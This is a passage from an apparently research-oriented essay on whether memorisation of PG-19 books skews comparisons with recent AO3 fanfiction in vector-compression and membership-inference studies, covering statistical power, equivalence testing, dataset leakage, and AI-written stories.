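Six models together are more informative than one. If memorisation raised capacity on PG-19 by 10 per cent in every model, there would be only about a 6 per cent chance that no model moved up a step. None did, and Pythia-1.4B was a step lower on PG-19. A uniform benefit of 5 per cent would go undetected about 28 per cent of the time. These figures assume that each model's true capacity on fanfiction is equally likely to lie anywhere within its step (on a logarithmic scale), that the two kinds of text are equally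 hard, and that the models are independent. They depend heavily on the assumption of equal difficulty, but the coarse steps alone don't make the result uninformative.

Passages with equal token counts can also differ in how much information they contain. Mezentsev and Oseledets tested lengths about 41 per cent apart and found mostly equal token counts on the two sources. They also measured the information in the reproduced passages, using the model's own cross-entropy. When both vectors were specific to the text, the fanfiction contained 5 to 11 per cent more information than the PG-19 text for the three Llama models, and 3 to 13 per cent less for the three Pythia models. Memory of PG-19 would make the books less informative to a model, which fits the Llama results, but Pythia is the family whose training data is known to include PG-19. Perhaps the two families differ in how well they handle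 old and new prose.

Tarasov and colleagues avoid the steps by adding one token at a time. This doesn't make the comparison much more precise, because passages vary so much. With 50 passages in each set and the spread they found for Llama-3.1-8B on PG-19, a difference would have to reach about 150 tokens, or 10 per cent, to be significant on a standard test.

The simplest measurement would have been the model's cross-entropy on the passages without any vector. Kuratov and colleagues must have computed this for both sets, since information gain is the difference between the cross-entropy without the vector and the cross-entropy with it, but their tables give only that difference.

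### How large a difference could 50 passages miss?

Kuratov and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the differences between PG-19 and fanfiction. The intervals below come from applying the standard formula to the published averages.

The main table doesn't define its ± figures, but they are almost certainly standard deviations over the 50 passages. If they were standard errors, the gain for Llama-3.1-8B would vary between passages by about 900 tokens around an average of 1,094, which is not credible. On that reading, the standard error of the difference in token gain for this model is

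√(127.6²/50 + 168.6²/50) ≈ 29.9 tokens

and the 95 per cent interval is the observed difference of 22.3 tokens, plus or minus 1.96 times that:

| Model | Token gain, PG-19 minus fanfics | 95% interval | As a share of the fanfic gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.0 | −4.2 to +4.2 | −6% to +6% |
| Pythia-410M | +0.1 | −4.5 to +4.7 | −6% to +6% |
| Pythia-1.4B | +5.1 | −6.1 to +16.3 | −4% to +11% |
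| Llama-3.2-1B | −23.4 | −55 to +9 | −12% to +2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −13.8 | −46 to +19 | −6% to +3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +22.3 | −36 to +81 | −3% to +8% |

These intervals treat the 50 fanfic passages as independent, but they came from only 21 stories. Two passages by the same author about the same characters tell a tester less than two passages from different stories. In the worst case, passages from one story are so alike that they count as a single observation, which leaves 21 observations if the stories contributed equally. The interval for Llama-3.1-8B then widens to about −58 to +103 tokens, or −5 to +10 per cent. The truth is probably somewhere between the two intervals. (The PG-19 passages may share books as well, which would widen it further.)

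The same calculation for information gain produces one barely significant difference. Pythia-160M gained 18 bits more on PG-19, with an interval from 0.3 to 36. This is weak evidence, because one such result among twelve comparisons is unremarkable, and the difference is no longer significant in the worst case for shared stories. The six models also probably used the same passages. If so, their results are not independent, and an unusually easy batch of fanfiction would shift them all in the same direction.

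### From "no difference found" to "no difference that matters"

When an interval includes zero, the data do not rule out zero or the other values in the interval. Luo and colleagues make this point about two of their own intervals, which include zero but "are not equivalence bounds".

To claim that two things are the same, a tester needs an equivalence test. This reverses the usual burden of proof:

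1. Before looking at the data, choose a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter.
2. Take as the starting assumption that the true difference lies outside the margin.
3. Test separately whether the data reject a difference above the upper limit and a difference below the lower one.
4. Claim equivalence only if they reject both.

With the usual 5 per cent error rate for each test, this amounts to checking whether the 90 per cent interval fits inside the margin. For Llama-3.1-8B, that interval runs from −27 to +72 tokens, or about −3 to +7 per cent. The result passes with a margin of 10 per cent and fails with a margin of 5 per cent. Allowing for the shared stories doesn't change either outcome.

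Only the upper limit matters for testing memorisation, because memorisation would favour PG-19. That limit is below 10 per cent for all six models, although the worst case for shared stories raises it to 11 per cent for Pythia-1.4B. This would be decent evidence against a large memorisation effect if token gain responded strongly to memorisation.

The right margin depends on the claim. Kuratov and colleagues wanted to show that a vector can hold over a hundred times more tokens than the roughly ten that encoders achieve. That conclusion would stand even if memorisation had inflated their measured capacities by half, so a very wide margin is reasonable. A researcher who uses PG-19 to decide which of two similar models predicts text better might need a margin of 1 or 2 per cent.

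Narrower margins require many more passages. Given the spread seen for Llama-3.1-8B, and assuming no true difference, a study would need about 130 independent passages in each set for an 80 per cent chance of passing at a margin of 5 per cent, and about 830 at a margin of 2 per cent. At 10 to 20 minutes per vector, the larger study would take roughly 280 to 550 GPU-hours. Many laboratories could afford that, but finding 830 suitable new stories by hand would be tedious.

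A model's capacity limits how much memorisation can improve its scores on old texts. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random sequences, which have no patterns to learn and can only be memorised. They found that GPT-style models store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, Pythia-1.4B could hold about 5 billion bits. The PG-19 training books contain about 2.6 billion tokens, so if the model stored nothing else, it could save about 2 bits per token.

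But Pythia was also trained on the rest of the Pile, and PG-19 makes up at most about 3 per cent of its training data, even counting repeated copies. If the books took up the same share of the model's memory, the saving would be about 0.06 bits per token, which would raise the capacity of a vector by roughly 1 per cent. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the scale of Llama 3. Spread evenly over those tokens, its memory comes to 0.002 bits per token.

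Llama 3's extreme compression of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and *Frankenstein* suggests that models memorise some books more than others. But for an obscure book that appears once or twice in the training data, these figures imply an effect far too small to detect with 50 passages. So Kuratov and colleagues should have expected an average difference near zero even if every model had trained on every book.

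### Estimating difficulty separately

One way to separate memorisation from difficulty is to measure difficulty with a method that cannot have memorised the books. The appendix of Kuratov and colleagues gives compression ratios that allow this comparison. With zlib, an ordinary compression program, the books were 2.6 per cent less compressible than the fanfics. With the method that uses Pythia-160M's predictions, they were 0.6 per cent more compressible. If zlib is a fair guide to difficulty, the model did about 3 per cent better on the books than their difficulty would predict. This figure is a *difference in differences*, meaning the gap between old and new texts for the model minus the same gap for zlib. Using the study's other ordinary compressors in place of zlib gives between 3 and 5 per cent.

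The estimate has the sign that memorisation would produce, but it is imprecise. The appendix doesn't give the number of passages behind these ratios. If each set had 50, a rough 95 per cent interval would run from −1 to +7 per cent, and allowing for passages that come from the same story would widen it.

The estimate of how much memorisation helped also depends on whether the differences are compared in bits or in percentages. Zlib needs 0.090 more bits per character for the books than for the fanfics, while Pythia-160M needs 0.007 fewer. Subtracting one difference from the other suggests that memorisation saved the model about 0.10 bits per character, or 8 per cent of what it would otherwise have needed. Using percentages instead gives a saving of 0.04 bits. The data don't show whether extra difficulty adds a fixed number of bits or a fixed percentage.

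Zlib is also a poor measure of how predictable prose is. Its compression ratio is 27 per cent higher on PG-19 than on random words, while Pythia-160M's is 139 per cent higher. Zlib therefore misses most of what makes a novel predictable to a language model, including any difference of that kind between old and new fiction.

Lesci and colleagues use differences in differences in a stronger form, which compares a model with its own earlier self. They take a copy of the model saved just before it trained on a batch of text, and a later copy. The improvement on that batch includes both memory and the general progress of the model, so they subtract the improvement on texts that the model never trained on:

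M = [H(seen, before) − H(seen, after)] − [H(unseen, before) − H(unseen, after)]

Suppose a model's loss on some old books falls from 3.6 to 3.1 bits per token after it trains on them, while its loss on new stories falls from 3.5 to 3.2 over the same period. The books improved by 0.5 bits and the stories by 0.3, so the estimate of M is 0.2. Comparing only the final scores would give 0.1, because the books were 0.1 bits harder to start with.

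This removes any fixed difference in difficulty. It still assumes that training on the text had no earlier effect on the model, and it assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without training on the books, the model would have improved by the same amount on both kinds of text. Parallel trends are doubtful for PG-19 and fanfiction, because a model that trains on thousands of other Victorian novels will get better at Victorian prose in general, and the formula would count this as memory of the test books. Old books that the model never trained on would make a better comparison. The method also requires copies of the model saved during training, which exist for Pythia. Lesci and colleagues applied it to the Pythia models and found stronger and longer-lasting memorisation in the larger ones.

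### Another model as the yardstick

A second language model, called a *reference model*, can estimate a text's difficulty much better than zlib, because it has learned grammar and some of the patterns of novels. Morris and colleagues count the bits a text needs under the reference model and subtract the bits it needs under whichever of the two models predicts it better. If a passage needs 3,000 bits under the reference model and 2,900 under the tested model, the tested model has memorised 100 bits. If the passage needs 3,200 bits under the tested model, the result is zero.

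Ustaomeroglu and colleagues point out that most memorisation scores make a comparison of this kind, and that the choice of reference determines what counts as memorisation. If the reference guessed every token at random, knowledge of English would count as memorisation. If it were a model trained only on modern web pages, knowledge of nineteenth-century prose would count too. A reference that had memorised the book would hide the memorisation the test is meant to detect. For PG-19, it is hard to find a model that predicts old fiction well but was not trained on these particular books.

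Their own solution is to split a collection at random and train two identical models, one on each half. When the models' scores are compared, what both models learn cancels out, and the remaining difference comes from the individual texts. For PG-19, each model would train on about 14,300 books, and no fanfiction would be needed. The method suits someone training or fine-tuning a model, but it cannot show what a finished model such as Llama 3.1 has memorised.

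Luo and colleagues used a simpler version in October 2026 to screen the books for their experiments. They computed the loss (cross-entropy) of each model on the first chunk of each book, and divided the loss of a small 125M model by that of a larger one. A ratio somewhat above 1 is normal, because larger models predict better. Two of the eight books stood out:

| Larger model | Book 0 | Book 1 | Most other books |
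|---|---|---|---|
| 760M | 3.69 | 1.44 | about 1.2 |
| 3B, trained on web text | 10.35 | 4.12 | about 1.3 |
| 3B, after further training on books | 8.83 | 2.67 | about 1.4 |

The six books they kept, numbers 2 to 7, came from PG-19. The two they dropped belong to the same numbered sequence, so those almost certainly came from it too. They are probably from the validation split, because the highest book number in the paper is 46 and that split has 50 books. If so, a model had become very familiar with books that were never meant for training.

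The small model needs about 4.8 bits per token on the books that Luo and colleagues kept. If book 0 was about as hard for it to predict, a ratio of 10 means the 3B model needed less than half a bit per token there, compared with about 3.7 bits for an ordinary book. No plausible difference in style would help one model that much and the other so little. Luo and colleagues say the ratios cannot establish whether any book was in the training data, or that the remaining books are free of contamination. A ratio of 1.3 could easily include a small benefit from memory, since nobody knows what the ratio would have been without it. The opening of a book may also be better known than the rest.

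This kind of screen can find a few heavily memorised books that would not show up in an average. Suppose two of the 50 PG-19 passages in the vector study came from books like book 0, where memory saves 3 bits per token. The average saving over all 50 would be 0.12 bits, about 4 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, which is too small to make the average look unusual.

The published standard deviations don't settle whether any PG-19 passages were memorised. With Pythia-160M, compression ratios varied nearly twice as much across the PG-19 passages as across the fanfics, with standard deviations of 0.75 and 0.41. A few memorised books could cause that. But the ratios from zlib, which isn't trained on any text, also varied more on PG-19 (0.16 against 0.07), so the books may just be more varied than the fanfics. Results for individual passages would show which explanation is right.

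### What holds without the comparison

Kuratov and colleagues mainly claim that a vector can hold far more text than encoders put into it, and the random words are better evidence for this than the fanfiction. Their origin and style don't complicate the result, and Llama-3.1-8B still reproduced 792 tokens of them, about 80 times what encoders typically achieve. Even if memorisation and knowledge of English explained the whole difference between 792 and 1,568 tokens, the claim would still hold, but with 792 rather than 1,568 as the number in the paper's title.

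The number of bits gained supports the same conclusion. The Llama models gained about as many bits on random words as on the books, so nearly all of them must come from the vector itself.

If the fanfiction stories were not in Llama-3.1-8B's training data, then the model can reproduce 1,568 tokens of unseen prose to the study's 99 per cent standard with the help of one vector. This conclusion doesn't require a comparison with PG-19, so it holds whether or not fanfiction is easier than old novels and however much of PG-19 the model remembers.

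The narrower claim, that training on PG-19 gives a model little advantage, is the only one that depends on the two sets of texts being equally hard. If they are, the study makes a large average advantage unlikely. Researchers who use PG-19 to measure perplexity need a more precise answer, and they would learn more from the models' unaided cross-entropy on the same passages, reported for each book.

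## Whether fanfiction posted after the cutoff is unseen and comparable

Both assumptions behind the comparison can fail, and most of the likely failures would hide memorisation. If a model has also memorised some of the new stories, its score on them includes a saving of its own, and the gap becomes

H(new) − H(old) = M(old) − M(new) + [D(new) − D(old)]

Suppose memory saves 0.3 bits per token on PG-19, and a third of the new stories leaked into the training data, with the same saving on each. M(new), the average saving across the new stories, is then 0.1, and the gap between the two sets falls from 0.3 to 0.2 even if their prose is equally hard to predict. If the fanfiction is easier, the gap shrinks further. Leakage and easier prose could therefore have misled Kuratov and colleagues, who found almost no gap.

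### Stated and real cutoffs

A developer usually states one cutoff date for data from many sources. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) checked such dates against what models had learned. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and computed each model's perplexity on every version. They call the month with the lowest perplexity the model's *effective cutoff* for Wikipedia, because a model should best predict the version closest to its training text.

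For Pythia and two other model families trained only on the Pile, the effective cutoff was March 2020, the date of the Pile's copy of Wikipedia. For the RedPajama models, it was in 2019, even though their training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023. That data also included several releases of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages whose new releases contain a lot of old text. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their methods often miss near-duplicates, such as versions of an article a few edits apart.

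An effective cutoff earlier than the stated one doesn't weaken the control, since it means the model has learned less from recent text than expected. The control would be weakened if the model had trained on text from after the stated date, which could happen if the date describes only the main training run and the developer added newer text in a later stage. The Wikipedia method would probably miss a small amount of late text, because it looks for the month the model knows best.

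For downloadable models, the release date is a firmer limit than the stated cutoff, because a model cannot have been trained on anything written after its release. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and Llama 3.2 in September 2024, so neither had seen a story written after October 2024, even if Meta's stated cutoff is wrong. The second run on fanfiction, by Tarasov and colleagues, is less secure because it included Gemma 3, which Google released in March 2025. For stories from late 2024, the only evidence that Gemma 3 had not seen them is Google's stated cutoff of August 2024. Models available only through a company's servers are harder still to check, because the company can update them without changing their names.

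### Posting dates on AO3

A posting date after the cutoff helps only if the author also wrote the story after the cutoff. AO3 lets authors choose a different publication date. It also dates a story saved as a draft by when the draft was created, which can be a month before the author posts it, according to *AO3: Warn for Old Publication Date on Drafts*, the description of a browser script. Both features can make a text look older than it is. When this happens, filtering by date excludes a few usable stories but doesn't let in any unsuitable ones.

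Reposted stories are a bigger problem. Many writers post the same story on several sites, and a story that has been on another site since 2019 can appear on AO3 as new in late 2024 if its author doesn't enter the original date. AO3 also imports whole archives. The Organization for Transformative Works (2023), the nonprofit that runs AO3, announced that it had finished importing three in December 2022, including The Kirk/Spock Fanfiction Archive. A tester can catch most reposts by searching the web for a few distinctive sentences from each story, which is quick for a set of 21.

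Long stories also tend to appear chapter by chapter. *FICSIM* (Johnson, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) shows the AO3 entry for an 82,212-word Star Wars story whose 24 chapters were posted between 20 April and 27 July 2023. For a model with a cutoff in June 2023, half of such a story could be in the training data. The tester therefore needs the date of the first chapter, which AO3 labels "Published". If Kuratov and colleagues used "published" in that sense, their stories don't have this problem.

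### How AO3's stories get into training data

In 2022 AO3's operators learned that Common Crawl contained stories from the site. That December they added code to ask Common Crawl not to scrape it, according to the Organization for Transformative Works' *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive*. They also limit how fast any visitor can download pages. They cannot withdraw existing copies, and they still allow search engines, the Wayback Machine and responsible academic collection.

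Authors can also lock a story so that only logged-in members can read it. Common Crawl says its crawler does not log in, so it should not be able to collect locked stories.

These measures cover only the copies on AO3, so a model may still be trained on copies from other sites. *Dated Data* gives the example of RefinedWeb, a training set built from Common Crawl that excludes everything from wikipedia.org. A model trained only on RefinedWeb still predicted some versions of Wikipedia articles better than others, and did best on versions from around January 2020, because other websites had copied the articles. People copy fanfiction much less than Wikipedia, but they have copied it on a large scale at least twice.

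The first time, in spring 2025, a user of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, uploaded the full text of about 12.6 million AO3 works. According to nyuuzyou's *Dataset Card for Archive of Our Own (AO3)*, the collection covered the publicly accessible works with ID numbers from 1 to 63.2 million. Fans found out in April, according to Fanlore's *2025 Unauthorised AO3 Scraping for AI Model Training via Huggingface*. Minkel (2025) reports in *Where the Wild Stories Are* that AO3 had nearly 15 million works at the time, so the dataset held about 84 per cent of the site. Hugging Face disabled access after a copyright notice, but this did not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

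The second wave of copying followed a security incident. AO3 went offline on 29 October 2026 and returned with reduced features on 15 November. Importing from other sites was still off on 4 December. The Organization for Transformative Works (2026) reported that no stories had been deleted and that it could not rule out the theft of its user database, but it has not reported a theft of stories. The new copies came from readers who missed the site and shared their downloads. *Fans cheer as popular online platform for spinoff stories nears full return* (Keaten, 2026) describes writers' anger at readers who put their stories on Google Drive without permission.

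Within days, a copycat site, ao3.life, was offering the stories to read and selling AI-made audiobooks. *Vibe Coded AO3 Clone Site Down After Fanfic Authors Buried It* (Cole, 2026) reports that the site closed on 2 November after a single day and more than 2,000 takedown requests. At least one author found all of their locked stories on it. The operator, Ganesh, explained in *An apology from Ganesh* that AI agents on 40 virtual machines had gathered files from shared drives and older datasets. The list of sources has over 70,000 links, and many of the files included drafts. Ganesh also named four similar sites run by other people.

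AO3's request to Common Crawl doesn't apply to any of these copies. Whether a developer has trained on them is unknown, but locking a story is now much weaker evidence that later models haven't seen it.

### How long a comparison set lasts

The 21 stories were new to the models that Kuratov and colleagues tested, but they will not be new to every later model. The study came out in February 2025, two months before fans discovered the dataset of AO3 works on Hugging Face. AO3 gives newer works higher ID numbers, and the dataset went up to ID 63.2 million, so it may well include the stories. For a model trained on data from late 2025, a tester would have to treat them as possible training data, like the books in PG-19.

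Publishing a comparison set shortens the time it is likely to stay unseen, because developers can easily collect a public dataset. If researchers publish only links, nobody can repeat the test on the same texts if writers delete their stories. *The AO3 Outage Exposed Fanfiction's Deep Divisions* (Minkel, 2026) reports that some writers planned to delete theirs when AO3 came back online.

Replacement stories are plentiful, as Keaten reports that users created nearly 2.6 million works on AO3 in 2025, about 7,000 a day. A tester can collect a new set for each new model and run the older models on it too, since a story from December 2026 is unseen by every model released before then. Without those extra runs, a change in scores from one year to the next could come from the stories instead of the models.

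### Familiar characters and modern prose

Fanfiction borrows its characters and settings, so a model's training data may contain a good deal of information about a story that was not in it. A model is likely to give a low probability to the unfamiliar name of an invented heroine when it first appears, but in a Harry Potter story "Hermione" is fairly likely once the preceding text has indicated the setting.

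This effect is probably small in long passages. If six familiar names each save 10 bits when they first appear, the total saving is 60 bits. After its first appearance, any name takes few bits, because the model can copy it from earlier in the passage. Llama-3.1-8B needs about 4,900 bits for a passage of 1,568 tokens, so the saving is just over 1 per cent. In the 80-token passages that Pythia-160M could handle, two such names would save 20 bits out of roughly 400, or 5 per cent.

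Fanfiction can also quote its source. A story that retells a Harry Potter scene may repeat lines that the model has memorised from the novel. The study doesn't report how much the 21 stories quote. Anyone with the texts could measure this by counting the long word sequences that also occur in the source books.

The age of the prose could have a larger effect. Models train mostly on modern web pages, and AO3's stories were in Common Crawl before the block, so modern fanfiction is a familiar genre even when a particular story is new. Johnson and colleagues argue that fanfiction is a reasonable substitute for contemporary literature, and cite research that found no significant difference in style between fan stories and the books that inspired them. But resembling contemporary literature makes fanfiction a worse match for PG-19, which contains none. They warn that a model which does well on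 their stories could still struggle with nineteenth-century English literature. PG-19 also includes nonfiction, since Project Gutenberg has many histories, sermons and travel books.

Some features of fanfiction make it harder to predict. Minkel points out that fan writing has always included stilted dialogue, odd plots, and incorrect spelling and punctuation. A model usually needs more bits to encode a misspelt word than the correct one. Kuratov and colleagues chose their stories by hand, so their set may have fewer of these features than AO3 as a whole.

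Nobody seems to have measured these effects separately. The study's ordinary compression programs compressed the fanfics slightly more than the books, but those programs contain no prior information about Hogwarts, so they can't show how much such information helps a language model.

### Stories written by machines

AO3 allows stories written with AI. A language model tends to choose words to which it assigns high probability, so its writing should be easier for other models to predict than a person's. A comparison set with many such stories would be too easy to predict, which would hide memorisation of PG-19.

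Estimates of the share of machine-written fanfiction are poor. According to Minkel, more than 5,000 works on AO3 carried a tag for generative AI in May 2025, including works whose authors used AI only for images, translation or grammar. Even if all of them were posted in the previous two years, they would be about 0.1 per cent of the works posted in that time. Minkel thinks the true figure is much higher, because readers' hostility to AI writing gives authors good reason not to admit to it.

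Figures from elsewhere are far larger:

- Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million web pages from Common Crawl. They estimate that 24 per cent of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, after correcting for the errors of AI detectors.
- *StoryScope* (2026) cites a sample of 14,000 self-published novels on Amazon, in which a detector flagged nearly 20 per cent as largely written by AI.
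- Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, studied more than 500,000 English conversations with ChatGPT. Over a third involved writing fiction, and users were especially drawn to fanfiction and erotica. The researchers don't know how much of it anyone posted.

None of these figures comes from AO3. Unlike authors on AO3, authors on Amazon can earn money from books they produce quickly. The ChatGPT figures show that people generate a lot of fanfiction, but much of it may be for their own reading.

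The web study also estimates that the share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. Working back at that rate suggests that about 11 per cent of pages contained AI text at the start of 2025, shortly after the 21 stories were posted. If fanfiction had the same share, two or three of the stories would contain AI text, and the chance that at least one did would be about 90 per cent. With the 0.1 per cent from AO3's tags, that chance is 2 per cent. The available data can't narrow this range much.

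Even the higher figure would probably not change the study's main result. Suppose, for illustration, that a machine-written story needs 20 per cent fewer bits per token than a human-written one. Two such stories among 21 would lower the set's average by about 2 per cent. But a tester who wants a margin of 1 or 2 per cent can't ignore an error of that size.

Filtering the stories with an AI detector can bias the comparison set. Binoculars, one of the detectors in the web study, relies on perplexity, so a tester who filters with it is selecting stories by nearly the same quantity that the test measures. The remaining stories could then be too hard for the model to predict instead of too easy. A detector that doesn't rely on perplexity is safer, but it still misses some AI-written stories and flags some human-written ones.

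The Pile's web pages end in 2020, and ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Fanfiction from 2021 and most of 2022 is therefore too late for Pythia's training data and too early for most machine writing. Llama 3 has no such period, because its stated cutoff is more than a year after ChatGPT's release. The problem gets worse with each new model, because later cutoffs call for newer stories, which are more likely to be unseen but also more likely to be machine-written.

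### FicSim

FicSim is probably the most careful use of recent fanfiction to evaluate models. Johnson and colleagues published it in October 2025 to test *embedding models*, which turn a text into a vector so that similar texts get similar vectors. It tests whether these models can detect that two stories share a plot, a theme or a tone. Well-known old books are unsuitable for this because the web is full of essays about them, and a model could reproduce what critics wrote.

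Each story had to be in English, have more than 10,000 words and carry detailed tags from its author. It also had to be begun and finished after December 2022, which excludes serials that started earlier. The final set has 90 stories from 46 fandoms, ranging from 10,001 to 488,772 words.

The researchers also asked every author for permission, through a procedure approved by their university's ethics board. The consent letter appears in *FicSim*, the first version of the project, by Johnson, Bertsch and Strubell. It promises that the researchers will not train models on the stories, will replace pen names with numbers, and will remove a story whenever its author asks. Anyone who wants the dataset has to agree not to train on it. These terms protect the authors and benefit the test by helping to keep the stories out of training data.

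An AO3 support member told the researchers that they could contact authors by leaving comments, but AO3 later suspended their account for spam because they had posted the same permission request under many stories. They appealed without success. After the suspension ended, they decided to stop collecting, and they advise others not to copy their procedure exactly.

FicSim uses a different date rule from the vector study. Its date, December 2022, is when AO3 asked Common Crawl not to crawl its site, which is earlier than the training cutoffs of some of the models tested, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The stories are therefore unseen only if the block worked and no other copies reached the developers. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that the restrictions don't guarantee this, and call the stories "relatively unlikely" to appear in training data. The dataset on Hugging Face makes that less certain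 for newer models, since it probably includes many public stories from 2023 and 2024.

This is acceptable for their purpose, because a model that has seen a story still has no published list of which other stories resemble it. A test of memorisation needs the stricter rule, since a single leaked copy could help a model predict the text.

One of FicSim's results also applies to the 21 stories, and is another reason to count the study's 50 fanfic passages as fewer than 50 independent observations. FicSim tested how closely each model's similarity scores followed various kinds of real similarity, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. Voyage-3-large, one of the stronger models, scored 41 for whether two stories had the same author and 13 for similarity of plot. Most of the other models were also much better at recognising authors than plots.

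### Other sources of new fiction

A tester who doesn't want to use fanfiction has three main alternatives, apart from old books that Project Gutenberg has only recently added. The table assumes a set of 50 passages of about 1,200 words, as in the vector study:

| Source | Cost | Rights | How long it stays unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanfiction | Free, apart from the work of choosing stories and asking authors | Authors hold the rights to their own text, and many oppose any use in AI | Until someone crawls or copies it |
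| Newly published novels | About $500 for 50 e-books at $10 each | Testers usually can't republish the text | Until a copy reaches a training set |
| Web serials | Mostly free | Much the same as fanfiction | Until someone crawls or copies it |
| Commissioned stories | $6,000 at 10 cents a word | A contract can permit testing and publication | As long as the testers keep them private |

New novels have professional editing and original characters. Yang and Jin (2025), in *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, collected 600 of them, published between 2024 and January 2025 and averaging 121,000 tokens. Because of copyright, they could release only plot and character summaries, so other researchers would have to buy the books to repeat the work. They describe the novels as verified to be absent from the models' training data, but their evidence, that all the models were trained on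 data from before 2024, is no stronger than the evidence for fanfiction. Self-published novels may also contain more machine-written text than fanfiction does, if the figure of nearly 20 per cent is roughly right.

Web serials, which are original stories published online in instalments, avoid borrowed characters but are just as exposed to being copied into AI datasets. Anime News Network (2024) confirmed that a 65-gigabyte AI dataset contained text from Shōsetsuka ni Narō, a large Japanese site for amateur novels. If a serial began before the cutoff, the model may also have learned its characters from the early chapters, even if the later ones are new.

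Commissioned stories are the only option with full control over dates and rights, but a precise test would be expensive. A margin of 2 per cent would need 830 passages, which come to about a million words, or $100,000. The tester would also have to trust the writers not to use AI. Outsiders can't check the result unless the stories are published, and published stories, like fanfiction, can end up in the training data of later models.

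## Membership tests and the difference between old and new writing

In 2023, before Kuratov and colleagues, researchers working on *membership inference*, which means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data, began using text from after a training cutoff as a stand-in for unseen text. By mid-2024, several groups had shown that the membership tests were mostly detecting differences between old and new writing. In the case closest to the fanfiction comparison, the old writing was PG-19.

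### Scoring a text

The simplest membership score is *plain loss*, the model's average cross-entropy on the text. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so a tester picks a threshold and guesses that any text with a loss below it was in the training set. This often fails because an easy text has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it.

*Min-K% Prob*, a score from *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023), leaves out the easy tokens. It averages the cost over a set S, the K per cent of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities:

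score = (1/|S|) · Σ log₂(1/pᵢ), summed over the tokens in S

K is often 20. The idea is that an unseen text usually contains a few words that the model considers very unlikely, and a text from the training data contains fewer. Here are two invented passages of ten tokens:

| Passage | Cost of each token (bits) | Plain loss | Min-20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a book in the training data | 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 4, 3, 2, 3, 4 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
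| From a new story | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 7, 8 | 2.4 | 7.5 |

Plain loss wrongly identifies the new story as the member because most of the story is easy to predict. Min-20% identifies the correct passage, but it would fail on an unseen passage of very plain prose, which has no unlikely words to show that it is unseen.

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) compared these two scores with three others. The first divides the loss by the text's size after zlib compression, the second subtracts a reference model's loss, and the third subtracts the average loss on slightly altered copies.

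Researchers usually compare scores by their AUC, the chance that a test ranks a random member above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose a test treats lower loss as a sign of membership, and three members have losses of 2.1, 2.6 and 3.0 bits per token, while three non-members have losses of 2.4, 2.9 and 3.2. The member has the lower loss in six of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 6/9, or 0.67. Many papers also report the share of members that a test finds when it wrongly flags only 1 per cent of non-members, since a test can be poor on average and still be reliable for a few texts.

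### New texts as the standard non-members

Evaluating a score requires texts whose membership is already known, and most developers don't publish their training data. The WikiMIA set, introduced with Min-K% Prob, uses dates to determine membership instead. Its members are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, and its non-members are pages from after 1 January 2023, so the set suits any model trained in between. The same paper introduced BookMIA, which consists of 512-token passages from books. Its members come from books that GPT-3 had memorised, according to earlier work, and its non-members come from books first published in 2023 or later.

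Min-K% Prob reached an AUC of 0.74 on WikiMIA with LLaMA-30B and 0.88 on BookMIA with GPT-3. Other researchers quickly adopted the approach. *SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) counted at least ten new tests evaluated on these sets or on others built the same way.

Pythia made a fairer test possible because it was trained on the Pile, which is randomly split into training and test texts. Duan and colleagues drew 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members from each of seven parts of the Pile and cut every text to at most 200 words. With the 12-billion-parameter model, the AUC on Wikipedia articles was 0.516 for plain loss and 0.517 for Min-K% Prob. No AUC exceeded 0.6 except on code from GitHub.

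One would expect results this close to guessing if models remember most texts only faintly. The capacity estimate by Morris and colleagues implies that training on an ordinary PG-19 book lowers Pythia-1.4B's loss on that book by about 0.06 bits per token. Judging by the spread in the 2026 cache study, loss differs between passages of PG-19 by about 0.35 bits per token. If the losses for trained-on and unseen books are both normally distributed with that spread, a test using loss alone would have an AUC of only about 0.55.

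Duan and colleagues then replaced the non-members with newer texts. With Wikipedia articles created from August 2023 onwards, the AUC of plain loss rose from 0.516 to 0.680, and that of the best score from 0.579 to 0.796. They also tested arXiv papers, keeping the members fixed and taking the non-members from successively later months. The AUC rose from 0.723 with non-members from August 2020 to 0.795 with non-members from June 2023. The model and the members stayed the same, so a change in what the model had memorised cannot explain the rise.

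They also set a threshold at which Min-K% Prob wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the new Wikipedia articles. At the same threshold, it wrongly flagged 35 per cent of unseen articles from the same period as the members. A tester who set the threshold using new articles would therefore wrongly flag more than three times as many of these older articles as expected.

*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) confirmed the problem by replacing the old articles in WikiMIA with old articles from the Pile's validation set, on which Pythia had not trained. Neither group then contained any members, so a sound test should have had an AUC of 0.5. Min-K% Prob had an AUC of 0.7, about the same as on the original WikiMIA, because it was separating the articles by period.

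### Sorting texts without a language model

If the two groups differ that much in language, a simple program should be able to separate them without using the language model. Meeus and colleagues tested this in *SoK*, as did Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*. Both used a *bag-of-words classifier*, which counts the words in a text, ignoring their order, and learns from labelled examples which words are typical of each group. They trained it on 80 per cent of the texts and tested it on the rest. The classifier has no access to the language model, so it cannot detect memorisation. If the groups differ only in membership, its AUC should be close to 0.5.

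These are the results of Das and colleagues, next to the best that anyone had reported for a test that used a model:

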